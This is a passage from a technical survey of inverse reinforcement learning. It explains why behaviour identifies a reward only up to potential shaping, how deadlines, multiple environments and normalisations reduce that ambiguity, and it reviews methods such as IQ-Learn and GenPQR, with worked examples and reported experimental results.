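Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that serve as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about one portal and ignored the others. Under the recovered reward, the optimal policy fell short by 0.389 on average with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20. For maximum-entropy IRL, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method explains the average behaviour, and on average the demonstrators ignore nearly every portal. A constant reward would have a shortfall of zero, so a small shortfall shows that the recovered reward is compatible with the optimal policy, but not that it matches the true reward.

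For large problems, Kim and colleagues replace the table of rewards with a neural network and turn the constraints into penalties. They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model that had to solve arithmetic problems by calling five tools, such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The test measured how often the trained model scored a perfect answer above one with at most one wrong call. This rate rose from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with all five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32%, below the 50% that giving every answer the same score would achieve.

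Kim and colleagues do not prove that training the neural version converges. They also acknowledge that observers may not know how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal behavior. In that case, they suggest starting with loose limits and gradually tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data.

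## What behaviour leaves undetermined about a reward

Many rewards may fit an agent's behaviour even if an observer has unlimited demonstrations, knows the dynamics and the discount factor, and has the right model of how the agent turns rewards into behaviour (which, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, behaviour alone cannot provide). For a soft-optimal agent, we can say exactly which rewards fit.

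### One free number for every state

If λ is the weight that a soft-optimal agent puts on entropy, its values satisfy a soft version of the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = λ log Σ over actions a of exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

It takes action a with probability π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ). Taking logarithms and substituting for Q gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

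The observer knows everything on the right except V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the policy contains no information about V. To see why, put any function v in place of V and call the resulting reward r_v. If v really were the value function for r_v, the Q-value of a in s would be λ log π(a|s) + v(s), and the value of s would be

λ log Σ exp(log π(a|s) + v(s)/λ) = v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s) = v(s)

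because the probabilities add up to 1. So v satisfies the soft Bellman equation for r_v. That equation has only one solution, so v is the value function, and the agent's policy under r_v is π.

Two of these rewards, r_v and r_w, differ by the potential-shaping term h(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) h(s′), where h = v − w. The reward of a soft-optimal agent is therefore identifiable only up to potential shaping.

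The same result follows from counting. A reward consists of |S| × |A| numbers, but a policy has only |S| × (|A| − 1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves one free number per state, or a million in a problem with a million states. Adding the same constant to every reward is the only one of these freedoms that is always harmless.

Setting v to zero everywhere gives the reward λ log π(a|s), under which all states are equally valuable and the agent has no reason to look ahead. An agent that plans far into the future can therefore behave exactly like one that cares only about the next reward. An algorithm can return a single reward by adopting a convention, such as fixing the reward of one action in each state, but the convention is not evidence about the agent.

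In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy leaves the same ambiguity about the reward as a soft-optimal one. An optimal policy leaves more, because it shows which action is best but not by how much. They also let the reward depend on the next state, and behaviour then reveals only the reward's average over the possible next states.

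### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues propose treating an ambiguity as harmless for a given use if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. Ambiguity in the reward is harmless for computing the best policy under the original dynamics, since shaping preserves that policy, but not for finding out what the agent wants or predicting its behaviour under new dynamics.

The two-state problem shows both failures. Suppose the true reward is 1 in R and 0 in L, γ = 0.9, and the shaping potential is 0 at L and −10 at R.

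| Action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Switch in L | 0 | 9 |
| Stay in L | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in R | 1 | 0 |
| Switch in R | 1 | −9 |

Under the original dynamics, an optimal agent with either reward goes to R and stays there. With the shaped reward, it receives 9 for moving to R and nothing afterwards. If it went back to L to collect the 9 again, it would lose 9 immediately for a later gain worth only 8.1. A soft-optimal agent with λ = 1 also behaves identically under the two rewards, switching out of L 71% of the time. Yet anyone reading the shaped reward would conclude that the agent enjoys moving to R and is indifferent to being there.

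Swapping the effects of the two actions in L makes "stay" lead to R and "switch" lead back to L. An agent optimizing the true reward still goes to R, for a discounted total of 9. An agent optimizing the shaped reward remains in L, choosing "switch" forever and collecting 9 a step. Its discounted total is 90 under the shaped reward but 0 under the true reward.

Rewards that depend on the next state can fail even more badly. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an action's dynamics change, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly could give that action any average reward under the new dynamics. Guaranteeing transfer therefore requires restricting the reward function or using data from elsewhere.

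Comparisons between short pieces of behaviour are another source of data. Suppose a person makes mistakes in these comparisons according to the formula that T-REX uses, choosing the better piece more often when its advantage is larger. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward of every possible transition, leaving no ambiguity from shaping. The comparisons include a single transition against an empty piece of behaviour worth 0, so how often the person prefers the transition reveals the size of its reward. A person who never made mistakes would reveal less, because their answers would show only the order. T-REX itself has weaker data, since it starts from a ranking of whole demonstrations.

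### Deadlines and rewards that depend only on the state

The argument for shaping assumed that the agent's task never ends. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studied soft-optimal agents with a fixed horizon, deterministic dynamics and a reward that does not change over time. Such an agent behaves differently as the end approaches, and the change can reveal the reward.

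In the two-state problem, an agent making its last decision considers only the immediate reward. With the true reward, both actions in L give 0, so it chooses each half the time. With the shaped reward, it switches 99.99% of the time because switching gives 9. One step before the end, the agent with the true reward switches out of L 71% of the time, which shows that being in R for the final step is worth 1 more than being in L. The agent's behaviour at these two steps determines the whole reward up to a constant.

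Kim and colleagues prove that, in environments where the agent can get from any state to any other, a long enough horizon identifies the reward if and only if the environment is aperiodic. An environment is aperiodic if no whole number above 1 divides the length of every round trip. A knight moving around a chessboard doesn't meet this condition, because all its round trips take an even number of moves. A king does, because it can return to its square in two moves or three. The knight would also meet the condition if it could skip a turn.

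Kim and colleagues give an algorithm that checks this in time proportional to the number of possible transitions. They suggest that a neuroscientist trying to infer what a mouse values should build a maze where the mouse can stay still. The neuroscientist would also need to know when the mouse expects the experiment to end, since the method depends on the mouse planning for that deadline.

The approach can fail when transitions are random. If every action is equally likely to lead to any state, the agent acts at random whichever state it prefers. Cao and colleagues extend the positive result to random dynamics when each state offers at least as many distinct actions as there are possible next states, a condition that is hard to meet in a large state space.

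Knowing that the reward depends only on the state can also remove the ambiguity, even without a deadline. Adversarial IRL relies on this, and Cao and colleagues give the exact condition, which is that a function of the state must be constant if, from each state, every action gives it the same expected next value. The two-state problem meets this condition because "stay" and "switch" lead to different states.

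The data can sometimes rule out a state-only reward. In the two-state problem, a soft-optimal agent with such a reward must switch out of L with the same probability as it stays in R, because both choices depend on the same difference in value. If an agent switches out of L 71% of the time but stays in R half the time, no state-only reward explains its behaviour.

### Watching the agent under two sets of dynamics

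Observing the same agent in a second environment can identify rewards that depend on actions as well as states. In the swapped version of the two-state problem, an agent with the true reward chooses "stay", which now leads to R, 71% of the time. With the shaped reward it would almost always choose "switch", so observing its choices there rules out the shaped reward.

In general, a reward that fits the behaviour under dynamics P₁ and P₂ must be a shaped version of the true one in both. As *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second change the reward in the same way, unless the change is trivial. The observer therefore has to look for solutions of

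h₁(s) − γ Σ P₁(s′|s,a) h₁(s′) = h₂(s) − γ Σ P₂(s′|s,a) h₂(s′) for all s and a

If only constant functions solve these equations, the two environments identify the reward up to a constant. In the two-state problem, the actions in R have the same effects in both versions, so h₁ and h₂ must be the same function h. "Stay" in L leads to L in one version and to R in the other, so h(L) − 0.9h(L) = h(L) − 0.9h(R). Therefore h(L) = h(R), which makes h constant, and the swap is enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

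Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned this into a computable test in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The equations have 2|S| unknowns, and the environments identify the reward if and only if the coefficient matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. All 100 pairs of random environments they generated, with 18 states and five actions, passed the test.

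An observer can use two agents with different discount factors instead of two environments. A second agent with the true reward but a γ of 0.5 switches out of L 62% of the time, whereas the shaped reward predicts 99%. But the observer must know both discount factors. In a small example from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), every pair of guessed discount factors yielded a reward that explained both agents perfectly, and about 40% of these rewards generalised badly to new tasks.

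Some ambiguity remains no matter how many environments the observer tries. Suppose the state includes the weather, which the agent cannot influence. An agent that loves sunshine and one that doesn't care will behave identically everywhere if their rewards are otherwise the same. Rolland and colleagues prove that variables the agent cannot influence always prevent full identification of the reward. Large state spaces will often have this problem, because descriptions of real situations contain many such variables, including market prices.

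An observer who only wants to predict behaviour in a third environment does not need the full reward. Rolland and colleagues show that the rewards fitting the first two environments all work in the third if and only if watching an agent there would not narrow them down further. Uncertainty about the agent's love of sunshine meets this condition wherever the agent still cannot control the weather. In a grid with 400 states and changing wind, they recovered a wrong reward from four experts who faced different wind patterns, but it still produced the right policy under a new pattern.

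Restricting the reward to a few known features can remove even this ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues also studied a model of a company that decides how much to invest while outside factors change its productivity. Two environments left the unrestricted reward far from identified, with a rank of 552 when identification required 799. When they wrote the reward as a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, the same two environments were enough to identify all three weights exactly.

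### How different is different enough

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows the agent's policies exactly. With finitely many demonstrations, two environments can satisfy the condition and still be too similar to be useful for determining the reward.

Suppose the second version of the two-state problem swaps the actions in L only 1% of the time. The rank condition holds, but the agent would choose "switch" in L 70.8% of the time under the true reward and 73.7% under the shaped reward. The observer would need about 1,000 choices before this gap amounted to two standard errors, compared with a handful if the swap were permanent.

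A large change in the transition probabilities does not guarantee that behaviour determines the reward either. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) describes two environments with two states, where the agent lands in the first state with probability 0.75 in one environment and 0.25 in the other. If its actions have no effect in either environment, its behaviour does not reveal which state it prefers. Giving one action a tiny effect satisfies the rank condition, but the exact opposite of the true reward still explains the behaviour almost perfectly.

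Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure the difference by an angle. The shaping changes possible under given dynamics form a subspace of the space of all rewards. Any two of these subspaces share the line of constant rewards, so the relevant angle is the second principal angle θ, the smallest angle between them once that line is set aside. If θ is small, a reward can be far from the true one yet close to both subspaces, just as a point can lie near two almost parallel lines but far from where they cross.

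Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if both experts are within ε of optimal under the recovered reward, the loss from using that reward under any other dynamics is at most

ε / (C sin²(θ/2))

where C depends on the problem. Halving a small angle makes the bound about four times as large. The bound is also very loose. With two actions, γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, just two of the factors in 1/C multiply to about two trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large and describe the worst case.

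Their experiments agree with the direction of the result. One expert crossed a grid in a north wind and another in an east wind. Stronger winds make the angle larger, and the rewards recovered from both experts transferred better to a south wind when the winds were stronger. They also prove that a reward recovered from a single expert transfers approximately to dynamics close enough to the original. This may be enough for a robot moving from a simulator to a slightly different real world.

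### Choosing which dynamics to observe

If an observer can change the environment, it makes sense to choose the changes that reveal most about the reward. A robotics laboratory can easily alter the weight of an object or the friction of a surface, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Villin and colleagues propose a method for choosing among a finite set of dynamics, with a guarantee on how well the resulting reward transfers.

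When the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the agent is soft-optimal with a known λ, the second derivative of the agent's optimal value with respect to the weights is a matrix H_P that depends on the dynamics P. For a direction v in weight space, vᵀH_P v measures how strongly the agent's behaviour under P would respond to a change in the weights along v. It is zero when that change amounts to potential shaping or affects the reward only in states the agent cannot reach.

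The method has two phases:

1. Take each set of dynamics in turn, collect demonstrations and estimate the weights, until the estimate is reliable enough to guide the choice.
2. At each further round, use the current estimate to compute every H_P, request demonstrations under the dynamics with the largest information gain, and update the weights.

If H_k is the sum of the matrices for the k rounds so far, the information gain is the largest value, over all directions v that the available dynamics can reveal, of

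vᵀH_P v / vᵀH_k v

A set of dynamics scores highly if it reveals something the earlier rounds left uncertain. In the two-state problem, an observer who had watched only the original version would choose the swapped version next.

Villin and colleagues measure error as the largest loss, under any of the available dynamics, from acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. They prove that after the first phase this error falls in proportion to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of rounds. The rate depends on how many independent aspects of the reward the dynamics can reveal, but not on how many sets of dynamics there are. Their bound for using each set in turn does grow with the number of sets, because that method keeps returning to uninformative ones. Under dynamics outside those available, aspects of the reward that no available dynamics reveal cause additional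 error, which more demonstrations cannot reduce.

They tested the method on random MDPs with 20 states, five actions and ten sets of dynamics. The table shows 100 times the largest loss on 1,000 new sets of dynamics after 100 demonstrations. In the "uniform" column, the ten training sets of dynamics all differed from each other to a similar degree, while in the "uneven" column some were much more alike than others.

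| Method | Uniform | Uneven |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without the first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with both phases | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Taking turns | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL under one set of dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning under one set of dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Varying the dynamics made the biggest difference in the uniform case, and choosing them well mattered more in the uneven case. With only one set of dynamics, the IRL reward transferred worse than a cloned policy, although transfer is the usual reason for preferring IRL to cloning.

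The other test used 100 mazes of 49 states with three goals of different value. Active choice without the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking turns achieved with 100, hence the claim that the method needs up to five times fewer demonstrations. The two-phase version, the one the guarantee covers, caught up after about 60. Villin and colleagues cannot compute how long the first phase should last, so they gave it a third of the demonstrations, and the results suggest this was too long.

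The method often chose mazes where the agent could not reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the agent wandered at random, which showed that it valued all the ordinary squares equally.

These problems are small enough for exact planning. Each time the method updates the reward, it has to find an optimal policy for every set of dynamics it has used so far. For larger problems, Villin and colleagues suggest training a neural network to produce the features and applying the method only to the weights of the network's last layer, but they have not tested this.

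## Computing rewards from action values, without repeated planning

One family of IRL methods avoids repeated planning by searching over Q-values instead of rewards. Getting from a reward to Q-values takes planning, but getting from Q-values to a reward takes one step. For a soft-optimal agent that puts a weight of 1 on entropy, the soft Bellman equation rearranges to

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), where V(s) = log Σ over actions b of exp(Q(s,b))

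This inverse Bellman step computes the reward for one state and action at a time, so it needs no sweeps through the state space. It can use a recorded transition from s to s′ instead of a table of dynamics, because Q(s,a) − γV(s′) equals the reward on average.

The difficulty is finding the right Q-values, because behaviour reveals only the differences between the Q-values in a state. An observer needs another assumption to fix their level, and the freedom to choose that level is the same freedom as potential shaping. Some Bayesian methods also use Q-values, but the methods in this section return a single reward.

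### Reading values from choices

Economists have used the inverse step since Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller published *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* in 1993. In the usual economic model, the agent always acts optimally, but before each decision it receives a random bonus for each action, which the observer cannot see. If the bonuses follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the agent's choice probabilities are the same as those of a soft-optimal agent. The Hotz–Miller inversion then recovers differences in value from the log-odds of the choices:

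Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)

Suppose an agent can either stop, which ends the task with a reward of 0, or continue, which leaves it in the same state. It continues 80% of the time, and its discount factor is 0.9. What is the reward for continuing?

Stopping has a Q-value of 0, because nothing follows it. A soft-optimal agent stops with probability exp(0 − V), which is 0.2, so V = log 5, or about 1.61. The log-odds of continuing are log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, or 1.39, so that is the Q-value of continuing. The inverse step gives

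r(continue) = log 4 − 0.9 × log 5 ≈ −0.06

Continuing has a slightly negative reward, 1.39 − 1.45 = −0.06. The agent usually continues anyway because doing so lets it choose again, which is worth 0.9 × log 5 = 1.45. In the economists' version, each new choice brings new random bonuses, and the agent can take whichever action looks better at the time. Someone who treated each decision in isolation would miss this value, take the log-odds of 1.39 as the reward, and wrongly conclude that the agent likes continuing.

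The two answers lead to different predictions. If a new rule ended the task after the next decision, whatever the agent chose, the agent would choose to continue 48% of the time with a reward of −0.06, but still 80% of the time with a reward of 1.39.

The calculation is easy because one action has a known value. If no action ends the task, the observer may still know the reward of some action b in every state, perhaps because b means doing nothing. Combining Q(s,b) = V(s) + log π(b|s) with the Bellman equation gives

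V(s) = r(s,b) − log π(b|s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,b) V(s′)

The equation is linear in the unknown V, which appears on both sides. Solving it means evaluating one fixed policy, "always take b", which is much easier than finding the best policy for each candidate reward.

### Training a classifier whose weights are a reward

In machine learning, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* (Klein, Geist and colleagues, 2012) introduced another way to avoid planning. A classifier that predicts an expert's actions usually scores each action and chooses the highest. The paper's method, SCIRL, uses the score w·μ(s,a), where μ(s,a) is the discounted total of each feature after taking action a in state s and then following the expert. If the reward is w·φ(s), a weighted sum of the features of s, this score is the expert's Q-value, as Arora and Doshi point out. Training the classifier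 therefore produces the reward weights w.

If the two-state problem has one feature for each state, with weights x and y, the classifier must score switching out of L (x + 9y) higher than staying there (1.9x + 8.1y). This is the condition from Ng and Russell's first linear program, except that the classifier excludes ties.

The feature totals depend on the expert's policy but not on w, so they need computing only once. Estimating them from data is harder, because demonstrations do not show what happens after actions the expert avoids. Klein and colleagues filled this gap with a heuristic, which let the method work from the expert's trajectories alone. They tested the method on a car-driving simulator. A follow-up, *A Cascaded Supervised Learning Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013), added a regression step for problems with unknown transition probabilities.

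Klein and colleagues proved that the expert's policy is near-optimal for the reward their method returns. That policy would also be optimal for a constant reward, so the guarantee is little evidence that the returned reward is the expert's own.

### IQ-Learn: one function for the policy and the reward

SCIRL still needs someone to choose the features. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) represents the Q-values directly with a neural network. It gets both the policy and the reward from this single Q-function, whereas adversarial methods train the two against each other. The policy is π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), and the inverse Bellman step gives the reward. For any fixed policy, each reward has exactly one Q-function, so searching over Q-functions excludes no rewards.

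The method maximises

J(Q) = E_expert[ φ(Q(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)) ] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)]

The first average is over the expert's states and actions, weighted by the discount, and s₀ is the starting state. The expression inside φ is the reward that Q implies. In Garg and colleagues' main version, φ(x) = x − x²/(4α), which discourages large rewards, more strongly when α is smaller. The last term subtracts what a soft-optimal agent with this reward would earn from s₀, including its entropy bonus. J is therefore high when the expert does nearly as well as possible.

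J is concave in Q, so if Q is stored as a separate number for each state and action, every local maximum is a global maximum. This guarantee is lost when a neural network represents Q, but training still maximises a single objective instead of training two networks against each other.

The objective has a simpler form. Along the expert's trajectories, the average of V(s) − γV(s′) equals (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)], because each subtracted value cancels the next one added. Substituting this and writing Q(s,a) − V(s) as log π(a|s) gives

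J(Q) = E_expert[ log π(a|s) ] − E_expert[ r(s,a)² ] / (4α)

The first term is the objective of behavioural cloning. The second penalises large implied rewards, and only this term depends on the dynamics. Cloning alone leaves the level of the Q-values in each state arbitrary, but the second term penalises sudden changes in level between one state and the next, because they would imply large rewards.

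Garg and colleagues use this form when recorded demonstrations are the learner's only data. When the learner can also act in the environment, they estimate the V term from an equal mixture of the expert's transitions and the learner's own. This keeps the values from overfitting to a few starting states.

IQ-Learn imitated well from very little data. With one demonstration of the simulated humanoid, it scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. On Atari, with 20 demonstrations per game, it reached the expert's level on Space Invaders and came close on Pong and Breakout. It took about 300,000 steps of practice, while GAIL still played almost at random after a million. Unlike T-REX, IQ-Learn did not need a ranking of the demonstrations.

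There is less evidence on the rewards. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the learned rewards had a 0.99 correlation with the true ones. But that test used the original dynamics, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on those dynamics, which makes them difficult to transfer to different ones.

The simpler form of the objective explains why. The cloning term is the same for every shaped version of a reward, so the penalty chooses among them, and it favours small rewards whether or not they are the agent's. Suppose a soft-optimal expert in the two-state problem starts in L and has a true reward of 0 in L and 1 in R. With unlimited data and a weak penalty, IQ-Learn would return these rewards:

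| Action | True reward | IQ-Learn's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Switch in L | 0 | −0.12 |
| Stay in L | 0 | −0.64 |
| Stay in R | 1 | 0.30 |
| Switch in R | 1 | −0.22 |

The true reward and IQ-Learn's reward produce the same behaviour. If the two actions in L then swap effects, an agent with the true reward goes from L to R 71% of the time. An agent with IQ-Learn's reward does so only 49% of the time, because it still prefers the action called "switch".

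### Classify, then regress

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025) make the choice among shaped rewards explicit. They substantially revised the paper in 2026, and the method is now called GenPQR, short for Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward.

Their starting point is Cao and colleagues' formula for the rewards that explain a soft-optimal policy, here with a weight of 1 on entropy:

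r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

where v can be any function of the state. With v at zero the reward is log π(a|s), so a classifier that predicts the agent's actions already provides a reward that fits.

If the dynamics and discount stay the same, the difference in value between two policies is the same under log π as under the true reward, so an analyst who only wants to compare policies can stop after the classification. Predicting behaviour under new dynamics requires the right v.

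To fix v, the analyst supplies a normalisation, which is a known average reward in each state:

Σ over actions a of μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s)

The weights μ(a|s) add up to 1. Putting all the weight on one action with a known reward, called an anchor, gives the economists' approach. Equal weights with g = 0 make the rewards in each state average zero. The analyst can also estimate g from other data. In medicine, for example, records of how patients fared under standard care might supply the average outcome for each condition, even if they omit each patient's treatment.

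Averaging the formula for r with the weights μ and rearranging gives

v(s) = g(s) − Σ μ(a|s) log π(a|s) + γ Σ μ(a|s) P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

where the sums run over a, and over s′ in the last term. This is the Bellman equation for evaluating a fixed policy, μ. It contains no maximum and no logarithm of a sum over unknown values, so it is linear in v and has exactly one solution.

In practice, the method estimates a Q-function for μ and computes the reward from that:

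1. Train a classifier on the demonstrations to estimate log π(a|s).
2. Set Q to zero everywhere.
3. For each recorded transition from s to s′ under action a, compute the target log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ Σ μ(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′), where the sum is over the actions a′ available in s′.
4. Fit a new Q to these targets by ordinary regression, and repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times.
5. Return r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ μ(b|s) Q(s,b) + g(s), where the sum is over actions b.

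In the stop-or-continue example, stopping is the anchor and g = 0. The first regression gives Q-values of log 0.2 = −1.61 for stopping and log 0.8 = −0.22 for continuing. The second leaves the Q-value of stopping unchanged and lowers that of continuing to −0.22 + 0.9 × (−1.61) = −1.67. Further rounds change neither value. Subtracting the anchor's Q-value from that of continuing gives −1.67 + 1.61 = −0.06, as before.

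The procedure does not require a particular kind of classifier or regression, and any imitation method that yields action probabilities, including adversarial IRL, can replace the classifier. The whole procedure works from recorded transitions. For continuous actions, a probability density replaces π and integrals replace the sums.

### How errors in the two stages add up

Van der Laan and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the recovered reward:

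error in r ≤ √C₁ × [ error in Q + (1 + γ√C/(1 − γ)) × error in log π ]

Each error is a root mean square over the states and actions in the demonstrations. The error in Q is the error that the regression adds to the classifier's mistakes.

The constants C₁ and C measure coverage. C₁ is the largest ratio of μ(a|s) to π(a|s), so it is large if the normalisation relies on actions the agent rarely takes. C is the product of C₁ and two similar ratios for states. The first is large if an agent following μ would spend much of its time in states that are rare in the demonstrations. The second is large if the demonstrated actions often lead to states that such an agent would rarely visit.

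If the agent takes the anchor action at least a quarter of the time in every state, and the states are covered perfectly, C₁ and C are both 4. With γ = 0.9, the bound multiplies the error in log π by 2 × 19 = 38, so an error of 0.01 could become 0.38 in the reward.

The coverage condition is sufficient but not always necessary. The stop-or-continue example violates it, because an agent that always stops enters the terminal state and never leaves, which makes C infinite. The method still gives the right answer in that example.

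For regression with a fixed set of functions, the bound falls in proportion to 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of transitions. It does not fall to zero if the functions cannot represent the updated Q-values. The part due to the classifier is also proportional to 1/√p, where p is the smallest probability that the agent gives to any action. If p is 0.01, this factor makes that part ten times larger. The method therefore has difficulty with an agent that rarely makes mistakes, because the reward of a bad action depends on the logarithm of a tiny probability.

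### Tests against known rewards

The closest earlier method is DeepPQR (Geng and colleagues, 2020). It also starts from an estimated policy and an anchor action, but it learns the anchor's value only from transitions in which the agent took that action. GenPQR's regression uses all transitions.

Van der Laan and colleagues compared GenPQR with DeepPQR in a simulated environment designed for DeepPQR, with five continuous state variables, five actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The simulated agents were soft-optimal, and the anchor action's true reward was zero. With 200 short trajectories in which the agent took the anchor action 16% of the time, the mean squared error was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a more common anchor action, the errors were closer, at 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR.

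A wider comparison used 1,000 trajectories:

| Method | Mean squared error | Correlation with true reward |
|---|---|---|
| GenPQR, policy from behavioural cloning | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| GenPQR, policy from adversarial IRL | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| DeepPQR | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 1.17 | 0.35 |
| Adversarial IRL's own reward | 2.17 | −0.01 |
| Log of the policy | 3.40 | 0.37 |

Adversarial IRL learned a reward unrelated to the true one, but GenPQR recovered a fairly accurate reward from the policy learned in the same training run. The test was hard for adversarial IRL because its learned reward depended only on the state, while the true reward also depended on the action. The regression method also mattered, as GenPQR's correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.49 when boosted decision trees replaced the neural network.

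An anchor action appears less often in the data when there are more actions to choose from. When the number of actions rose from five to 40 with the same number of trajectories, observations of the anchor fell from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

The last experiment, with 20 actions, tested a normalisation estimated from data. A second dataset recorded states and outcomes but not actions. When it contained 5,000 trajectories, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with the anchor alone. With only 100 trajectories, the extra data made no clear difference.

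### Assumptions that more data cannot check

In all these simulations, the discount factor and the normalisation were correct. The stop-or-continue example shows what happens when they are not. The reward for continuing is log 4 − γ log 5, so the observer's choice of γ determines even its sign:

| Assumed discount factor | Inferred reward for continuing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | −0.06 |
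| 0.99 | −0.21 |

Each row explains the agent's behaviour perfectly.

Normalising the reward for stopping to 0 can also change the sign of the inferred reward for continuing. Suppose the true reward for stopping is 1, perhaps because the agent can sell its equipment. Then V is 1 + log 5, and the reward for continuing is 0.04 instead of −0.06. If the task were to end after one more decision, this agent would continue 28% of the time, but an observer who had set the reward for stopping to 0 would predict 48%.

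A wrong weight on entropy does less harm because, as Skalse and Abate found, it leaves the ranking of policies intact.

A good fit to the behaviour is no evidence that the agent is soft-optimal, because any policy that gives every action some probability is soft-optimal for some reward. The method would also infer a reward of −0.06 for an agent that continues 80% of the time out of habit, without looking ahead. Van der Laan and colleagues note that the reward is still well defined in such cases but need not be the agent's.

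*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) develops statistically efficient estimates of quantities that depend on the recovered reward. Efficient estimation reduces sampling error, but it cannot correct a wrong discount factor, anchor or model of the agent.

### Pooling many agents

Coverage is easier to improve, because other agents may have visited the states that one agent avoids. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) extends GenPQR to many agents that face the same dynamics but have different rewards. In the paper's example, a railway is closing a line and wants to predict how commuters will reroute. It needs to know how each commuter weighs speed, cost and crowding, but it has seen each one on only a few routes.

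Simply merging the data would produce one reward for everybody. Tran and colleagues instead assume that the agents' choices have a low-rank structure. For each agent i, they take the log-odds of every action against a fixed reference action and write them as a weighted sum of k shared functions:

log π_i(a|s) − log π_i(a₀|s) = W_i1 φ₁(s,a) + … + W_ik φ_k(s,a)

All agents share the functions φ, and each agent i has its own weights W_i. A classifier learns φ and the weights from the pooled demonstrations, with a penalty that favours simple structure, so nobody has to supply reward features.

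Sharing functions across users can greatly reduce the number of parameters. One of their test problems, a simulated recommender system, has 6,561 states and 11 actions. Separate tables of log-odds for 128 users would contain about 9.2 million numbers in total, while four shared functions and their weights need about 290,000.

The assumption concerns behaviour, so an analyst can test it on the demonstrations. It may not hold even if the agents' rewards are weighted sums of a few features, because planning turns rewards into choices non-linearly. In the experiments, setting k too low made the results gradually worse, and setting it too high did little harm.

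An agent no longer has to visit every state. If a user has never been shown documentaries, the method can learn that user's weights from their other choices, and the shared functions for documentaries from other users' choices. Those other users' tastes must differ enough for the method to separate the functions. If k is 2 and everyone who watches documentaries has identical tastes, the method can learn only one combination of the two functions for documentaries. Tran and colleagues tested this by deleting observations from the agents that were most informative about one such combination. The error in that combination grew more than when they deleted the same number from other agents.

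### The shortcut behind the speed-up

GenPQR's second stage is linear apart from a fixed offset, so the reward for a weighted sum of functions is the same weighted sum of their rewards. This suggests running the regressions once for each of the k shared functions and combining the results, instead of running them for every agent.

There is one obstacle. The calculation needs log probabilities, and turning log-odds into log probabilities means subtracting

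c_i(s) = log Σ over actions a of exp(W_i1 φ₁(s,a) + … + W_ik φ_k(s,a))

which is not linear in the weights. Doing this exactly takes a separate set of regressions for each agent. Tran and colleagues leave c_i out and apply the second stage to the log-odds themselves. They give a formula for the resulting error, which need not be zero when actions affect where the agent goes.

The error can be serious. In the stop-or-continue example, if stopping is both the reference action and the anchor, the log-odds are 0 for stopping and 1.39 for continuing. The regressions leave both unchanged because the anchor's value is always 0, so the shortcut returns a reward of 1.39 for continuing. This is the same reward we would get by treating each decision in isolation, and it omits log 5, the value of being able to choose again.

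The shortcut did much less damage in Tran and colleagues' own tests. They compared it with the exact calculation in 12 settings, measuring performance by the correlation between recovered and true rewards. The exact version was better in five, the shortcut was better in five, and the other two showed no clear difference. None of their three problems depends on a choice between ending the task and continuing, where the omitted term varies most between actions.

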